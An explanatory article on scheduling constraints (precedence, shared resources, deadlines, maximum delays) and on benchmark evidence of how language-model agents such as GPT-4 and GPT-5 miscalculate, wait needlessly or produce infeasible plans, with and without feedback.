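# Why language-model agents break time and resource constraints in multi-step plans, and whether feedback repairs them

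## What a valid schedule requires, and how agents produce one

Scheduling means choosing when to start each of several actions, given that some must wait for others and some need the same tool or worker. Researchers began studying it intensively in the 1950s for large industrial and military projects. It has since come up in assembly lines, timetables, evacuation plans and experiments on spacecraft, as Artigues, Hartmann and Vanhoucke (2025) describe in *Fifty years of research on resource-constrained project scheduling explored from different perspectives*.

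In the 2020s, researchers began giving such problems to language-model agents. A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. An agent is a program that lets such a model choose actions to reach a goal, such as commands to a robot, calls to other software or moves in a simulated kitchen. Agents often write plans that seem sensible but cannot work, because two jobs need the same oven at once or the last job ends too late. The first step in diagnosing such a plan is to identify the rule it breaks.

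### Actions, constraints and makespan

An action is a single piece of work, and its duration is the time from its start to its end. A plan gives every action a start time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, write a plan as a set of pairs, each pair an action and the moment it begins. If action *i* starts at time *t<sub>i</sub>* and lasts *p<sub>i</sub>* minutes, it ends at *t<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>i</sub>*, and a handful of rules can restrict the start times:

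- Precedence: action *i* must finish before action *j* may start, so *t<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *t<sub>j</sub>*.
- Exclusive resource: only one action at a time can use a certain tool, station or worker. If *i* and *j* both need it, then either *t<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *t<sub>j</sub>* or *t<sub>j</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *t<sub>i</sub>*.
- Deadline: action *i*, or the whole plan, must finish by time *d*, so *t<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *d*.
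- Maximum delay: action *j* must begin no more than *m* minutes after action *i* ends, so *t<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *t<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>i</sub>* + *m*.

Precedence, deadlines and maximum delays can each be written as a single inequality. An exclusive resource requires two inequalities joined by "or" for any two actions that need it, because either action could go first. Much of the difficulty of scheduling comes from choosing between these orders.

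A feasible plan breaks none of the rules. In *Resource-constrained project scheduling*, Brucker, Drexl and colleagues (1999) require a schedule to be both time-feasible and resource-feasible. (They measure a maximum delay from the start of one action to the start of the next. If durations are fixed, a limit measured from the end of the first action can be converted to this form by adding that action's duration.) A feasible plan may still have a long makespan, which is the time from the start of the plan to the end of its last action.

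The worker is often an exclusive resource too, though many actions do not need the worker throughout. A cook can do other things while a roast is in the oven. *TimeArena* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) builds this distinction into a simulated household, where washing a teapot occupies the agent but boiling water does not. In one example, a washing machine runs for 20 minutes and hanging up the clothes takes 5. The agent can also make a pot of tea and still finish everything in 25 minutes, because it can do all the tea-making while the machine runs.

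### One cook, one oven

Cooking a small dinner involves every kind of rule. There is one cook, and the oven holds one dish at a time. No job may stop and resume later, and moving a dish in or out of the oven takes no time. The washing-up is left over from earlier, so it can happen at any point. Everything must be finished by minute 57.

| Action | Minutes | Occupies | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
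| Chop potatoes | 10 | cook | none |
| Roast potatoes | 30 | oven | after chopping |
| Plate potatoes | 5 | cook | after roasting |
| Season fish | 5 | cook | none |
| Bake fish | 15 | oven | after seasoning |
| Plate fish | 5 | cook | after baking, starting within 2 minutes of its end |
| Wash up | 10 | cook | none |

Suppose first that the cook does one thing at a time and waits while the oven is on. The durations add up to 80 minutes. This plan meets the constraints on the order of the actions and the use of the oven, as well as the two-minute limit on the fish, but it misses the deadline by 23 minutes.

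Suppose instead that the cook overlaps as much as possible and forgets that there is only one oven. The potatoes roast from minute 10 to 40. The cook seasons the fish from 10 to 15, bakes it from 15 to 30, washes up from 15 to 25 and plates the fish from 30 to 35. The plan ends at minute 45, after the cook plates the potatoes. The cook never has to do two tasks at once, but both dishes are in the oven from minute 15 to 30, so this 45-minute plan is impossible.

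The best valid plan takes 55 minutes:

| Minutes | Cook | Oven |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | seasons fish | empty |
| 5–15 | chops potatoes | fish |
| 15–20 | waits | fish |
| 20–25 | plates fish | potatoes |
| 25–35 | washes up | potatoes |
| 35–50 | waits | potatoes |
| 50–55 | plates potatoes | empty |

No plan can finish before minute 55, whichever dish goes into the oven first. If the fish goes first, it cannot go in before minute 5. The two dishes need the oven for 45 minutes in total, and plating the potatoes takes 5 more, so the earliest finish is minute 55. If the potatoes go first, they cannot go in before minute 10. They then come out at minute 40, the fish bakes until minute 55, and plating it ends at minute 60.

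A cook who begins by chopping therefore cannot finish in the shortest possible time. If the potatoes then go into the oven first, the meal takes at least 60 minutes. If the cook instead seasons the fish next and bakes it first, seasoning ends at minute 15, baking at 30, roasting at 60 and plating at 65. Chopping first is still a natural choice because the potatoes take longest, and it would have been right with two ovens.

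The cook has 20 minutes of other work but only 15 minutes to do it in while the fish bakes, so some of it has to wait. The washing-up does not fit in the idle five minutes from 15 to 20. If the cook starts it at minute 15, it lasts until 25, but the fish comes out at 20 and plating has to start by 22. Baking the fish a little later does not work either. For plating to start at 25, baking must end no earlier than 23, so the potatoes roast from 23 to 53 and reach the plate at 58, one minute late.

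A rule of thumb that works in the TimeArena household fails in this kitchen for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues used a greedy-like strategy to find the best possible times in that household: the agent starts as early as possible every action that leaves it free, and never idles while there is something to do. Their household has durations, dependencies and occupied objects, but no maximum delay. This kitchen does have a maximum delay, and a cook following the rule would go to the sink at minute 15.

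The dinner also shows why success rates from different experiments are hard to compare. The cook could start the 55-minute plan two minutes late and still meet the deadline. The resulting 57-minute plan breaks no rule, but the 2026 auto-formalization study by Zhang and colleagues would mark it wrong, because it counts a plan as correct only if it meets every constraint and has the shortest possible makespan. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025), a simulated kitchen for testing agents, is more lenient and accepts any run that reaches the goal within 1.5 times the smallest possible number of steps. *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (Lin, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) requires only the shortest possible time as an answer, which a model can get right without writing a schedule.

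### Why sharing makes the shortest schedule hard to find

When cooks and ovens are unlimited, the shortest makespan is easy to compute. The actions and precedence rules form a directed acyclic graph. Each action is a point, each rule is an arrow from the earlier action to the later one, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. An action can start once every action pointing to it has finished, so its earliest start is the largest value of earliest start plus duration among those actions. One pass through the graph in precedence order gives the earliest start of every action. The chain with the longest total duration is the critical path, and that duration is the shortest makespan.

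The dinner has three chains. The potatoes take 10 + 30 + 5 = 45 minutes, the fish takes 5 + 15 + 5 = 25, and the washing-up takes 10. The longest chain takes 45 minutes, the same as the plan with an imaginary second oven. Lin and colleagues built their benchmark on this calculation. The work grows in proportion to the number of points plus the number of arrows in the graphs they use, so a computer can easily handle even a project with thousands of actions. They note that limited resources require a different formalism.

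With a single oven, either the fish or the potatoes must go in first. Baking the fish first adds an arrow from baking to roasting. The longest chain is then season, bake, roast and plate potatoes, which takes 55 minutes. The opposite arrow gives chop, roast, bake and plate fish, which takes 60 minutes. Once either arrow is in place, the problem is easy again. Artigues and colleagues describe the general problem in the same way. If a group of actions would overload a resource by running together, at least one extra arrow has to separate two of them, and the task is to find the set of extra arrows that keeps the longest chain as short as possible.

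Scheduling is hard because there are so many possible sets of ordering relations. Ten dishes can pass through one oven in 3,628,800 different orders, even before considering the cook's tasks. For four actions with no precedence rules between them, Artigues and colleagues count 219 possible sets of ordering relations. A scheduling program needs to examine only the 24 orders in which four actions can be listed, placing each action as early as the constraints allow, but that number also grows rapidly as actions are added.

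Sharing resources also complicates the idea of a critical path. With unlimited ovens, chopping is critical, so any delay to it delays dinner, but the seasoning can wait 20 minutes. With one oven, the seasoning is critical and the chopping can wait five minutes. Larger problems may have several equally short schedules, each with its own critical actions. Artigues and colleagues therefore call criticality ill-defined and misleading once resources are limited, a point they trace back to 1964.

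Two standard models describe tasks that share resources. In job-shop scheduling, each job is a fixed sequence of operations, each operation needs a particular machine, and a machine handles one operation at a time. The dinner is a job shop with two machines, the cook and the oven, plus a deadline and a maximum delay. Resource-constrained project scheduling is more general because a resource may come in several units. If a team has five technicians and each riveting job needs two, two riveting jobs can run at once but not three.

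Both problems are NP-hard, meaning that they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists widely believe that no method can solve all cases of an NP-hard problem without the running time exploding as the cases grow. (NP-complete is the corresponding term for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a schedule of at most 57 minutes exists.) In *Complexity of Flowshop and Jobshop Scheduling*, Garey, Johnson and Sethi proved that job shop scheduling is NP-hard even with only two machines. Project scheduling includes job shops as a special case, so it is at least as hard. *The Complexity Landscape of Resource-Constrained Scheduling* notes that project scheduling remains NP-complete even with a single resource and no precedence rules. For example, if an oven has room for several dishes of different sizes, the cook has to work out which of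 them fit in together. If it has room for only one dish, the total time is the same in any order.

Without deadlines or maximum delays, the cook can always produce a feasible plan by doing everything in sequence, and the only difficulty is finishing quickly. A tight deadline rules out the sequential plan. Brucker and colleagues point out that with maximum delays, even deciding whether a feasible schedule exists is NP-complete.

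These results concern how hard the worst cases become as problems grow. Even some moderately sized cases are hard, and Artigues and colleagues mention projects of 60 activities that exact methods have not solved in almost thirty years. But a program can schedule the dinner by trying two oven orders, and NP-hardness does not explain why a language model fails on seven actions. NP-hardness also does not make a finished plan hard to check. A verifier, a program that tests the plan exactly against the constraints, only has to go through the inequalities one by one.

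### How an agent arrives at a plan

In the simplest arrangement, open-loop planning, the model writes the whole plan before any action runs, so it gets no feedback along the way. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues test two versions. In one, the model outputs only a list of actions. In the other, it also writes, before each action, an estimate of the state the kitchen will be in. The model uses this estimate in place of an observation, so if it wrongly lists the oven as free at minute 15, every later step is based on that error.

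With step-by-step feedback, the model chooses one action, observes the result, and then chooses the next. The best-known form is the ReAct pattern, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*. They describe an agent as basing each action on its context, the record of all observations and actions so far. ReAct also lets the agent write thoughts, pieces of text that neither change the environment nor bring back an observation, but join the context and can guide later choices. In the kitchen, the agent might observe at minute 5 that the fish is ready and the oven is empty, write that the fish should go in now so that the oven is free by minute 20, and then put the fish in. The simulator returns the new state, and the cycle repeats.

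Later versions vary in how much of the record they keep. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave the model its instructions, an example, the current state and only the previous step's thought and action. They found that this worked better and cost less than keeping the full record.

The original ReAct experiments suggest what observation can and cannot do, though they used a 2022 model, Google's PaLM, and tasks without timing. Yao and colleagues examined samples of right and wrong answers to questions that called for looking things up in Wikipedia. When the model reasoned without lookups, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of its failures. With ReAct, they found no such failures. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% without lookups, and this included a characteristic error in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

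Observations also cover only what has happened so far. If the agent chops first, the observation at minute 10 is that the potatoes are chopped. No rule has been broken yet, but the deadline can no longer be met. Similarly, starting the washing-up at minute 15 breaks no rule at the time, but it leads to an error at minute 22, when the cook's hands are still in the sink.

In re-prompting, the model writes a complete plan and a verifier or simulator tests it. If the plan fails, the program returns it to the model with a message about the failure and a request for a new plan. For the 45-minute plan, the message could be a bare notice of failure, or it could state that the fish and the potatoes are both in the oven from minute 15 to minute 30. As long as the plan has run only in a simulator, the model can still change what happens at minute 0. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) uses re-prompting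 for puzzles based on the railway game Railbound, where the planner cannot intervene once the trains are moving, so the whole plan has to work.

Some systems mix the approaches. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), which was tested with a robot and in a simulated household, prompts the model again whenever an action fails because a precondition isn't met, as when the agent tries to walk through a closed door. The error messages ranged from the words "Task Failed" to an explicit statement of the cause. The model then proposes a corrective action and continues from the point of failure, without rewriting the earlier steps.

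In all of these, the model does direct planning, meaning it writes the schedule itself. The alternative is formalization, in which the model translates the task into a formal language and a solver computes the schedule.

A second attempt can succeed by luck, so the natural comparison for re-prompting is also a fresh retry, in which the model gets neither the failed plan nor any message about it. If a model solves a task three times in ten and its attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will produce a working plan 51% of the time, even without feedback. Raman and colleagues included a version of this comparison for single actions, in which the system tried the model's other highly ranked suggestions without telling it what had gone wrong.

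## Order and duration: schedules with unlimited resources

With unlimited cooks and ovens, a single pass through the graph gives the shortest makespan. The model doesn't have to make the hard choice of which job uses the oven first, so if it gets the task wrong, it must have misread the task, miscalculated, or failed to write out a complete answer.

### Adding, comparing and ordering

Lin and colleagues put a calzone recipe into their prompts as a worked example. Preheating the oven takes 10 minutes, rolling out the dough 10, adding the filling 15, folding 5 and baking 25. Rolling, filling and folding must happen in that order, and baking can start only once the calzone is folded and the oven is preheated. Steps may overlap unless one must finish before the other starts.

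Rolling ends at minute 10, filling at 25 and folding at 30. The oven is hot at minute 10. Baking can start only when the calzones are folded and the oven is hot, at minute 30, so the calzones are ready at minute 55.

Lin and colleagues divide this calculation into adding durations, comparing them, and reasoning about the constraints. A model that adds up all five durations gets 65 minutes because it misses that the oven can heat while the cook works on the dough. A model that starts baking as soon as the oven is hot gets 35 minutes, but that answer could come from either of two mistakes. The model may have compared the two routes to the baking step and picked the earlier finish instead of the later one, or it may have left out the rule that folding comes before baking.

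Real models make all these kinds of mistake. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 ran steps one after another when they could have overlapped, even in easy tasks. They also describe an answer that converted three weeks and one hour to 5,041 hours, which is thirty weeks and one hour.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar mistakes in newer models. In a plan for becoming a famous author, GPT-5-mini counted 90 days of writing practice as 90 hours, so its total was about 86 days short. Gemini 3 Flash listed every rule for a breakfast of scrambled eggs correctly but failed to compare the times at which two steps finish. The eggs can go into the pan only when the pan is hot and buttered, at 310 seconds, and the eggs are whisked, at 360 seconds. The model's total was 930 seconds instead of 980, which is the total if the eggs are poured at 310 seconds, before they are whisked.

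### GPT-4 on everyday tasks

AsyncHow, a benchmark Lin and colleagues published in 2024, contains about 1,600 everyday tasks. Roughly 1,000 come from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and the rest from ProScript, an older collection in which people marked the order of the steps. For the WikiHow tasks, GPT-3.5 estimated how long each step takes, and GPT-4 proposed which steps must wait for others. The researchers kept a task only if at least four of five GPT-4 answers agreed. An ordinary program then computed the shortest time, so the correct answers do not depend on any model's ability to schedule. The model under test receives the steps, durations and precedence rules, with a note that resources are infinite, and must output the shortest possible time.

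The measure of difficulty is the number of points and arrows in the graph, including an artificial start and end. The graph for the calzones has seven points and seven arrows, so its difficulty is 14.

The percentages of correct answers depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 19.9 | 13.0 |
| Task and "Let's think step by step" | 22.4 | 12.9 |
| Three examples with bare answers | 24.8 | 10.7 |
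| Three examples with worked reasoning | 22.6 | 65.7 |
| Worked examples, with a graph supplied | 29.0 | 73.0 |
| Worked examples, and an instruction to build a graph first | 35.5 | 77.7 |

GPT-4 gained more than 50 points from seeing the reasoning written out, whereas GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing. The last two rows are versions of the Plan Like a Graph technique. Before reasoning about the time, the model receives or writes two lists, one showing which steps each step leads to and the other giving the durations. For the calzones, the first list links step 1 to step 5, step 2 to step 3, and so on. The lists contain no new information, but they spare the model from recovering the structure from the sentences.

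GPT-4 did better with a graph it had written itself than with an error-free graph generated by a program. After looking at sample answers, Lin and colleagues attributed this to where each graph appears. The supplied graph is in the middle of the prompt, where a model can easily overlook it, while the model's own graph comes immediately before its reasoning.

Plan Like a Graph leaves durations in words such as "10 min" or "60 days", so the model still has to convert units. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) removes that step in its graph version of the AsyncHow tasks by stating every duration as a number of minutes. Lin and colleagues had already found signs that conversion matters. When they asked for the longest path in 2,000 artificial graphs with plain numbers on the arrows, GPT-4 did much better than on the everyday tasks, though GPT-3.5 improved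 little. Part of GPT-4's difficulty therefore lay in turning the text into a graph.

Accuracy fell as graphs grew, even when the graphs were clean, and on AsyncHow it fell under every kind of prompt. Tasks with a difficulty of 18 or more were hard even for GPT-4 with the best prompt, though scores rose slightly from 20 upwards, where there are few tasks and they mix fewer units of time. Both models did better when every step followed the last, which required only adding durations, or when all the steps could run at once, which required only comparing them. Tasks that combined adding and comparing under precedence rules were harder.

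### From 5 actions to 100

Newer models have surpassed these results and leave little room for improvement on AsyncHow. When Zhang and colleagues tested four small models from 2025 and 2026 on 320 AsyncHow tasks, direct planning without worked examples produced the right time in 94.4% of cases on average. Scores ranged from 88.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 96.6% for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Better models explain only part of the gain over GPT-4's 13%, because the new prompt also required a list of every action and precedence rule. That is close to Plan Like a Graph, so GPT-4's 78% is the fairer comparison.

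To test larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues built AsyncPlan-XXL, which contains 600 tasks with between 5 and 100 actions each. A program first builds a random graph by ranking the actions and drawing arrows from lower to higher ranks, which prevents cycles. It rejects graphs with too few connections or a trivial critical path, and enforces a minimum width so that some actions can always run in parallel. Gemini 3 Flash then generates a name and a duration for each action and copies the precedence rules word for word. The correct makespan is the length of the critical path.

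The invented stories are only loosely realistic. For example, one errand to buy stamps includes two drives to the post office. A model therefore cannot rely on everyday knowledge to guess the order and has to use the rules.

The larger graphs also have more arrows per action. Those with 5 actions have about 4 arrows, and those with 100 have about 271. The average number of actions with more than one predecessor rises from 0.3 to 66. Each of these actions requires the comparison that Gemini 3 Flash got wrong in the breakfast example, and even a small chance of error each time would make a correct total unlikely.

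The calzone example shows why Zhang and colleagues require both a valid plan and the shortest possible makespan. A plan that omits the hot-oven rule still takes 55 minutes, because preheating is not on the critical path, but it would allow baking in a cold oven. A plan can also follow every rule and be needlessly slow, like the 65-minute one. Requiring both conditions made little difference to direct planning on AsyncPlan-XXL. Across all sizes, 40.8% of answers had the right makespan and 39.3% met both conditions.

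This table shows the percentage of correct plans for each model at selected sizes, with 50 tasks per size. The last column is the percentage of outputs, across all four models, that were missing or not in a valid format.

| Actions | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 35B | Average | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 100 | 96 | 84 | 83 | 4.5 |
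| 15 | 22 | 94 | 94 | 98 | 77 | 1 |
| 20 | 18 | 94 | 68 | 100 | 70 | 8 |
| 30 | 4 | 60 | 6 | 90 | 40 | 29.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 68 | 19 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 77 |

The average success rate falls from 96% to 5% as the number of actions grows, but no single model follows that curve. Small models stop being able to plan at different task sizes. Gemini 3 Flash fails most tasks with 15 actions, while Qwen3.6 35B, an open-weight model, still solves nine in ten with 30.

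Zhang and colleagues also checked the parts of each answer separately. Across all sizes, the models listed the right number of actions in 61.3% of tasks and got every duration right in 61.3%. They reproduced 61.1% of the precedence rules. These near-identical figures suggest that a model usually either copied the whole task correctly or produced nothing usable. Scattered errors would have made the figures differ, because one wrong duration in a list of 50 fails the check on durations but leaves the rules intact.

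Unusable output accounts for most of the failures at 100 actions, but the models also make more calculation errors as the number of actions grows. Among usable outputs, the share of correct plans falls from 96% at 5 actions to about 57% at 30 and 22% at 100. Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest example. It got 78% of the 15-action tasks wrong, although only 1% of all outputs at that size were unusable, so nearly all of its failures there must have been complete answers with the wrong total.

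The reason so many outputs were unusable is less clear. The prompt asked for only the answer, in JSON, a text format for structured data. A plan with 100 actions required a list of 100 durations and hundreds of rules. The error category combines missing and malformed answers, so it does not show whether a model reached its output limit, stopped early or made a formatting error. Length alone probably doesn't explain the failures, because the same models successfully wrote almost the same lists when a solver was to compute the schedule, although there they could correct a rejected list up to three times. The models may have used up their output calculating the total and never finished the answer. Whatever the cause, the 5% reflects both how well the models schedule and how reliably they deliver a complete answer.

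### Constraints scattered through a conversation

AsyncHow and AsyncPlan-XXL list the precedence rules, but colleagues planning a project mention them in passing, along with their working hours and days off. *TCP* (temporal constraint-based planning; Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can assemble a schedule from such a conversation.

Each of the 600 problems is a dialogue between two people about a project with three tasks. Half the projects fit into a day and half into a week. The dialogue gives durations and precedence rules, and it may also mention time zones, lunch hours, days when someone is away, or a rest someone needs between tasks. The model must give the earliest hour or date the project can finish. The two people are limited resources, so the problems test more than order and duration, but three tasks leave few arrangements to consider.

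A program generated each problem in plain, schematic language and found the answer by exhaustive search. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote each problem as a natural conversation. A second check by the same model flagged 43 of the 600 dialogues, which the researchers revised by hand. Five doctoral students solved ten problems each from the dialogue alone, and all 50 of their answers matched the program's.

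GPT-4.1 answered 10% of the problems correctly when it replied directly, barely more than the 9% from random guessing. When told to reason step by step, it reached 58%. Models trained to reason at length before answering did best, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 71% and o4-mini 81%. All three models date from spring 2025.

Even the best models handled a simple chain of three tasks more reliably than a project in which two tasks could run at the same time. In one example, Sarah in eastern Australia needs two hours to choose an episode of a web series. Collecting comments from YouTube and collecting them from Reddit then take an hour each. Sarah can do one of the collections after a break, and Michael, in the eastern United States, can do the other when his working day begins, which finishes the project at 15:00 GMT. The model gave all three tasks to Sarah. Her compulsory breaks pushed the last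 one into the next day, and the project finished eleven hours late.

In other schedules, an early mistake about a date or time zone made the later tasks wrong too. In a conversation on 7 September about a project starting on the 11th, the model scheduled the first task on the 7th and had everything finished by the 9th. In another, it took Central European Time to be two hours ahead of GMT instead of one, so it scheduled every later task an hour too early. In a third, it converted Sarah's working hours correctly but scheduled her to begin at 22:00 the evening before the project was due to start.

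The conversational wording caused some of the errors, but about two-thirds of o4-mini's errors remained on the schematic versions of the same problems, where it scored 87%. Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of about 7,400 tokens (pieces of text) to reason about the schematic versions, against 6,000 for the conversations. Ding and colleagues also found that wrong answers tended to have shorter outputs. They suggest that models reason too little about natural-sounding problems, though the pattern does not prove that more reasoning would have corrected those answers.

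The order in which constraints appear may matter too. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) varied the wording, the story or the order of the constraints in the same scheduling problems. Changing the order had the clearest effect on how many constraints the models broke, although it leaves the problem the same.

Their study also has the closest evidence on a stronger model, since Zhang and colleagues tested only small ones. Its problems involve shared resources, and the models had no tools. GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 96% to 100% of the job-shop problems, depending on difficulty, while GPT-5.4 at its default settings produced none. These problems average about 700 constraints, so a strong model can write a long, consistent schedule. But on project scheduling with a fixed duration for each activity, GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 57% of the easy problems and only 4% of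 the hard ones, even though doing the activities one at a time in a permitted order would have satisfied every rule.

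## Overlapping tasks and needless waiting

An agent that does one action at a time wastes the minutes in which an oven or a washing machine runs by itself. To use those minutes, an agent has to recognize that it is free, find another action that can start, and return when the first one ends. Zhang and colleagues built TimeArena in 2024 to measure how well language models do this, and found that the models of the time mostly waited.

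### GPT-4 in TimeArena

TimeArena has 30 tasks, ten each in cooking, housework and laboratory work. The agent gets one, two or three tasks at once and must finish them all as quickly as possible. One cooking task is to make beef fried rice, which requires cooked rice, fried beef and a clean dish. Washing the dish occupies the agent, while cooking the rice occupies the pot but leaves the agent free.

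The agent is not given the durations in advance. The simulator reports that washing the dish takes two minutes only when the agent starts washing. The agent therefore has to guess which unattended action is longest and most worth starting early.

The simulator also replies to every mistake, with a different message for each of five types:

- The action does not exist or has the wrong format.
- The object does not exist.
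- An earlier action is still missing, or the agent has already done this one. The message can include the reason, for example that the shrimp is still raw.
- The action does not suit the object, such as reading a potato.
- Another action is using the object. Robotouille also refuses actions at an occupied station.

A run ends in failure after five wrong actions in a row, or when time runs out at 40 minutes per task. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on ten tasks or combinations in each setting. GPT-4, in its version of November 2023, did far better than the rest. None of the other six completed more than 20% of the pairs in any scenario. These are GPT-4's results, with times averaged over successful runs only:

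| Scenario | Tasks at once | Completed (%) | GPT-4's time (minutes) | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 90 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| Cooking | 2 | 70 | 52.6 | 35.0 |
| Cooking | 3 | 40 | 76.3 | 52.5 |
| Housework | 1 | 100 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| Housework | 2 | 100 | 34.5 | 23.6 |
| Housework | 3 | 90 | 54.8 | 35.4 |
| Laboratory | 1 | 90 | 18.7 | 16.1 |
| Laboratory | 2 | 50 | 39.2 | 24.6 |
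| Laboratory | 3 | 60 | 60.3 | 35.5 |

GPT-4 completed all ten pairs of household tasks, which makes them the cleanest comparison, but it took 46% longer than necessary. The laboratory tasks leave the most room for overlap, since the shortest time for two is only about one and a half times that for one, yet GPT-4 took more than twice as long for two as for one. The laboratory comparison is rough because GPT-4's averages exclude the runs it failed, but it shows no sign that GPT-4 worked on one experiment during the pauses in another.

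### What the waiting consists of

In TimeArena, waiting is an action that takes one minute. Zhang and colleagues sorted every action the models took and found that more than half of the valid ones were waits. Only a small part of this waiting was necessary, which by their definition means that no other action could have started at that moment.

This count overstates the time lost, because waiting for five minutes counts as five actions while washing a cup for five minutes counts as one. Waiting also counts as a correct action, which makes a model look more competent than it is. About 89% of Gemini Pro's actions were correct, close to GPT-4's 91%, yet Gemini Pro never completed a pair of cooking tasks.

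Some of the needless waits came from models that were stuck. Vicuna, Mistral, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 often stalled early at a low score, then alternated between a wrong action and a wait until time ran out. A model might try to cook a potato that it had not chopped, receive an error message, wait a minute and try again. Because a wait is a valid action, it kept the model from reaching the five consecutive errors that would have ended the attempt. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to explain each action, they often answered that waiting would pause the incorrect action. After the wait, they still failed to use the error message to choose a different action.

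These loops and GPT-4's slowness both produce unnecessary waits, but they are different failures. A model in a loop cannot find the next valid action, so telling it to use its time better would not help. GPT-4 usually finished its tasks but left idle time between steps.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 used several appliances at once by repeating the pairs of cooking tasks with only one pot, one fryer and one oven. GPT-4's completion rate fell from 70% to 50%, but its successful runs took about as long as before (51.6 minutes, compared with 52.6). If it had been running two pots at once, losing one should have slowed it down. They conclude that GPT-4 rarely tried to work in parallel.

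The test supports a narrower conclusion because it could not detect other kinds of overlap, such as chopping vegetables while the only pot is on the stove. The fall in completion is also puzzling, since an agent that never uses two pots at once should not need a second. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the limits made it harder for GPT-4 to break the tasks down, but the fall amounts to two combinations out of ten, which could be chance.

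### Telling the agent not to wait

If GPT-4 simply failed to think about its free time, a better prompt might have fixed the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried three alternatives to the plain prompt. This table gives the percentage of pairs completed, with the average minutes for successful runs in parentheses:

| Method | Cooking | Housework | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 70 (52.6) | 100 (34.5) | 50 (39.2) |
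| ReAct | 60 (45.3) | 90 (28.6) | 70 (38.7) |
| Self-planning | 10 (37.0) | 50 (35.2) | 50 (36.4) |
| Reflexion | 0 | 50 (52.2) | 40 (51.5) |
| Shortest possible | (35.0) | (23.6) | (24.6) |

The ReAct prompt instructed GPT-4 to think before each action, look for actions it could run in parallel, and avoid waiting when it could start something else. Successful runs became faster in cooking and housework, and in housework the gap to the shortest possible time shrank by roughly half. Zhang and colleagues still describe overall performance as similar to that of the plain prompt, and note that GPT-4 still struggled to tell when a wait was unnecessary. With three cooking tasks, the completion rate fell from 40% to zero. Because the prompt added both written thoughts and the instruction not to wait, their effects cannot be separated.

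In self-planning, GPT-4 worked out the dependencies, estimated the durations and wrote a plan that favored starting long unattended actions early. It then carried out the plan in the simulator. This approach is close to the greedy strategy that Zhang and colleagues used to find the shortest times, but GPT-4 completed only one in ten pairs of cooking tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have misread the actions and dependencies, that its guesses about durations may have led to further errors, and that it may have followed a flawed plan too rigidly when the simulator's replies contradicted it.

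In Reflexion, the model diagnoses its mistakes in writing, devises a new plan and tries again with those lessons in its context. It never completed a pair of cooking tasks this way. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lessons, which became less accurate as the dependencies between actions grew more complicated. In the other two scenarios, the model also completed fewer pairs with Reflexion than with the plain prompt, and its successful runs took longer.

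### Several cooks in ParaCook

*ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models in a kitchen with up to three cooks. A single model plans for all of them. It has to fill each cook's pauses and divide the work so that no cook stands idle while another does everything.

The kitchen is a grid inspired by the video game Overcooked. The model receives a map, recipes, the duration of every action and an order for one to four dishes. Moving one square takes 1 unit of time, chopping takes 4, cooking in a pot takes 16 and cooking in a pan takes 24. There are two workstations of each type. In the basic experiment, the model plans open-loop, with a separate list of actions for each cook. Combining six types of food, four order sizes, three team sizes and five maps gives 360 problems.

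GPT-5 completed 65% of the orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47%, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 45%, Claude Opus 4.1 13% and Qwen3-Max-Preview 2%. When also prompted to reason about the intermediate states, GPT-5 completed 73%. On a smaller set of the same kind of problems, people completed every order.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also divided the time of successful runs into moving, waiting and processing food. Here GPT-5 used the prompt that asked for reasoning:

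| Difficulty | Planner | Moving | Waiting | Processing | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | GPT-5 | 43.2 | 2.1 | 9.3 | 54.6 |
| Easy | Human | 37.7 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 49.2 |
| Medium | GPT-5 | 75.4 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| Medium | Human | 64.5 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 77.4 |
| Hard | GPT-5 | 74.3 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 88.1 |
| Hard | Human | 60.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 73.6 |

GPT-5 waited less than people did on easy and hard orders, and somewhat more on medium ones. On hard orders it took 14.5 units longer than people overall, and 13.7 of those units came from its cooks walking too far.

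This is a large change from GPT-4's needless waiting in TimeArena, though the two experiments differ in more than the model. ParaCook provides every duration in advance, so the planner can arrange the whole plan before it starts, whereas TimeArena reveals durations as the agent acts. The table also leaves out the orders GPT-5 failed. Most failures in ParaCook have little to do with timing. Plans sent cooks onto squares occupied by workstations, had them use a station from too far away, or had them pick something up when their hands were full.

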